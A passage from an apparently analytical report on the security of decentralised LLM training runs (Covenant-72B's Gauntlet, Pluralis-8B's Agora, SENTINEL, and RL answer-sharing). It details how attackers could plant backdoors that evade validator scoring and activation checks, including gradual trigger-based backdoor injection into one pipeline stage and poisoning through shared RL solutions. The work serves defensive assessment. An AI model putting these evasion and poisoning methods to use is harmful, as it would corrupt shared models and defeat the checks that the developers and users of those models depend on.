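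Covenant AI chose which updates to accept with a scoring system called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, where they used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A program called the validator tries out a contributor's update $\Delta_p$ on a random sample $D$ of the training text and measures how much the loss falls:

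$$\text{score}_p = L(w_t, D) - L(w_t - \beta\Delta_p, D)$$

Here $w_t$ is the current model and $\beta$ is a small step size. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. A harmful update usually gets a negative score.

A good score doesn't prove that the contributor did any work. All the updates are public, so a cheat could copy someone else's, or register several times and send the same update from each account. Gauntlet therefore assigns each contributor its own portion of the text. An update should help more on text that the contributor trained on than on other text, so the validator compares the two scores and keeps a running average of the result:

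$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\left(\text{score}_p^{\text{assigned}} - \text{score}_p^{\text{random}}\right)$$

Each comparison counts as $+1$ or $-1$, and the constant $\gamma$ sets how slowly the average changes. Honest contributors build up a positive average, while a copier's stays near zero because its update has no special connection to its assigned text.

The loss scores vary a lot from one round to the next, even when a contributor changes nothing, and the validator has time to test only a few contributors per round. So it ranks those few against one another and adjusts a long-term rating for each, using a system designed for multiplayer games. A contributor's overall score is its rating multiplied by $\mu_p$. Tests that need less computation cover many more contributors, and in the 2025 version each failure multiplied $\mu_p$ by 0.75. A contributor could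 fail by sending its update late, using the wrong format or working from an outdated copy of the model.

The validator then selects the contributors with the highest overall scores, up to 20 in Covenant-72B, and every participant averages the selected contributors' updates. Before averaging, Gauntlet rescales the updates relative to their median size. Like clipping, this prevents model replacement, in which a contributor takes over the model with one enormous update.

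The payment rule also discourages fake accounts. In the 2025 version, doubling the gap between a contributor's score and the lowest score quadrupled their pay, so running one strong machine earned more than splitting it into several weak ones. This deters people who want money, but a saboteur may not care about the lost income.

Lidin and colleagues tested the ratings in simulations with one contributor that processed extra data and another that had fallen three rounds behind. The ratings identified both, but neither was an attacker. They also say that equalising the size of the updates greatly reduced the effect of faulty or malicious contributors in practice, but give no measurements. They acknowledge that Gauntlet may fail to detect some malicious behaviour, and that one bad update can do damage before the sender's rating falls.

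That second risk is considerable. In the 2025 run, the validator tested five contributors per round but averaged the updates of 15. At least ten updates therefore entered the model untested each round because their senders had done well earlier. An attacker could earn a good rating honestly and then start to cheat, much like the fake crowd workers who answered most items truthfully.

### Pluralis-8B

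The company Pluralis Research relied more on checking participants' software before they joined. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues describe its system in *Agora* (July 2026). Between 14 May and 23 June, the company used Agora to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. Outsiders, 176 people or organisations in all, contributed 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. About 60 machines were connected at once.

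Agora splits the model into seven stages, each with several layers, and an outside machine holds only one of the five middle stages. It receives numbers called activations from the stage before, processes them and returns the results for the next stage. Machines with the same stage train separately and average a twentieth of their parameters every 20 steps. Pluralis ran all the machines for the first and last stages and at least four in each middle stage. Only Pluralis's machines did the averaging.

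Pluralis had machines in every stage, so it could have put the whole model together. Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever has the whole model, but that is true only of the outside contributors. Pluralis's access is an advantage for security, because someone has to be able to test the finished model.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
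| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Who could join | Approved participants | Anyone with eight B200 chips | Anyone with a suitable graphics card and connection, if there was room |
| Contributors at one time | Up to 14 | 16.9 accepted on average | About 60 |
| What a contributor held | The whole model | The whole model | One stage |
| Training operations | $6 \times 10^{22}$ | About $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{22}$ |

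Anyone could apply to join the Pluralis-8B training run, but the system rejected 99.98 per cent of 3.3 million requests, mostly because the run was full. The requests came from only 612 internet addresses, about a third of which eventually got in.

A program called the Authorizer checked each machine's memory and connection speed, its user's identity, and whether the machine was running an unmodified copy of the official software. Avraham and colleagues explain that the software check is meant to stop participants from corrupting gradients or poisoning the model. The Authorizer then issued a short-lived signed credential, which Pluralis could refuse to renew if it wanted to expel the machine.

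This approach is vulnerable because the official program runs on someone else's computer. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that, once a machine has joined, the operator can't connect to it or confirm that it is doing the work. They don't explain how the Authorizer recognises altered software, so it is hard to judge how easily someone could fool it. If an altered machine did get in, the averaging step would offer little protection, because it uses an average weighted by how many examples each machine processed rather than a median or another robust rule.

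Their tests covered machine failures but not attacks. Some machines disconnected halfway through sending their parameters, while others stopped responding or missed successive averaging rounds. Training slowed when fewer than about 85 per cent of the expected machines completed the averaging, and recovered once the faulty ones had gone. No test machine did what a competent attacker would do, which is to send wrong numbers in the right format and on time.

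In the live run, the training loss stayed close to that of a comparison run in a data centre, despite 607 departures. This is good evidence that Agora can cope with unreliable machines. It also suggests that nobody seriously damaged the model's general ability, but a backdoor wouldn't have shown up in the loss.

### What the checks would miss

Gauntlet has the same weakness. Suppose one token in a million in the test sample follows a trigger, and a backdoor raises the loss on that token by 10. The average loss rises by only 0.00001, far too little to notice. If the trigger is rare, the sample probably won't contain it at all, and then the backdoor won't change the score.

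Comparing assigned and random text also doesn't help if the attacker trains properly on the assigned text and adds the backdoor too. The attacker doesn't need a very good score, since about 70 per cent of the active contributors in Covenant-72B were accepted in an average round. Gauntlet would also pay the attacker for the honest training.

Some features of the run make a backdoor harder to plant. Each accepted contributor supplied only about 6 per cent of an average update, and later training by the others might erase the backdoor. Covenant AI also did its own fine-tuning afterwards, which removes some kinds of backdoor but not others. But Shejwalkar and colleagues thought an attacker could realistically falsify the updates of 0.01 per cent of phones, and 6 per cent is 600 times that share. An attacker with several suitable machines would have a larger share still.

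No published experiment seems to have tested a backdoor against Gauntlet or Agora. In the closest experiment, described in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) attacked a model divided into stages, like Pluralis-8B. They split a 1-billion-parameter Llama model into four stages and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled only the second stage and never saw the model's input or output text.

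Before the run, the attacker trained a private copy of the model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger word, changing only the second stage. The difference between the altered stage and the original gave the attacker a direction, $\delta$, in which to push the shared model. During the run, the attacker repeatedly added a tenth of it to its own stage:

$$w_{\text{stage}} \leftarrow w_{\text{stage}} + 0.1\,\delta$$

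The loss on finance conversations hardly changed. But when harmful requests included the trigger, the share of safe responses fell from 80 to 6 per cent. After further safety training, the attack still worked on more than 60 per cent of requests. Safety training removed the backdoor when the attacker added all of $\delta$ at the start, so adding $\delta$ gradually made the backdoor harder to remove as well as less noticeable.

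This shows that controlling one stage can be enough to plant a backdoor, but Pluralis-8B would have been a harder target. In the experiment, nobody else had a copy of the attacker's stage, whereas Agora repeatedly averages each machine's parameters with those of other machines. Ersoy and colleagues also started from a finished model that the attacker could study in advance. A model being trained from scratch keeps changing, so the attacker would have to keep updating $\delta$.

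### Checking the numbers between stages

*SENTINEL*, a paper by Pluralis researchers (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), describes a defence for models divided into stages. Trusted checking machines between the stages keep a running average of the activations and gradients that pass through, and flag any machine whose numbers differ too much from that average. A machine that is flagged repeatedly is banned from the run.

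One test used a model with 600 million parameters spread over 128 machines, a quarter of them malicious. Without protection, corrupted activations raised the final loss from 3.8 to as much as 11.8. With the checks, these attacks never raised it above 3.85. The checks caught none of the machines that reversed the signs of some gradients, but those attacks raised the loss only to between 3.94 and 3.99. In a test with 4 billion parameters and 176 machines, the checks caught about 69 per cent of the attackers, and the loss was close to normal.

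Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that the attacks their method misses do little harm. That is reasonable for sabotage meant to ruin the model, the only kind they tested, but it doesn't follow for a backdoor. The method also assumes that everyone is honest for the first thousand steps and that attackers always make up less than half of each stage. It doesn't check the averaging of parameters. Avraham and colleagues don't mention using it for Pluralis-8B.

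### When strangers send answers

In reinforcement learning, contributors can send written answers instead of model updates. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies groups in which each participant solves problems with its own model, shares the solutions and trains on everyone's. A program rewards solutions with the right final answer but doesn't check all the text before it. A malicious participant can therefore insert unwanted text into a correct solution, and training on the rewarded solution makes the other participants' models more likely to produce that text too.

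With one malicious participant out of four, the honest models learned to put a meaningless phrase in nearly all their solutions within about 40 training steps. In another test, they learned to write that 2 + 2 = 5 about 90 per cent of the time when the sum came up. They also learned to load a software library that an attacker might control, and did so more than half the time.

Strangers' answers are easier to inspect than their model updates. Blagoev and colleagues tried checking how probable each answer was under an honest model and asking another language model to judge it. These defences stopped every attack except one that taught the models to write correct but needlessly long answers. The probability check works mainly when all participants have the same model.

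### How far these runs are from the frontier

A successful attack on one of these runs would currently affect a fairly weak model. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on a broad exam-style test, slightly above the 65.6 per cent of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. But Covenant AI has published the model for anyone to use, so a backdoor could spread to anything other developers build on it.

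The largest internet training runs used about a thousandth of the computing power of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Their computing power had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold at the frontier, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI considered this unlikely before 2030. The networks might grow 30- to 3,000-fold, judging by past volunteer computing projects and the amount of Bitcoin mining equipment.

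The two runs reported since then don't suggest faster progress. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computing power as INTELLECT-1, whose report came out 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than growth at the frontier, though two runs are a weak basis for a trend. Pluralis-8B used only half as much computing power as INTELLECT-1.

Epoch AI also expects that trust problems won't ultimately prevent large runs, but its argument covers only unreliable machines, not malicious ones. The comparison with Bitcoin is too optimistic. Bitcoin can accept work from anyone because checking a result takes a tiny fraction of the effort of producing it, and no equally easy and reliable check exists for a model update.
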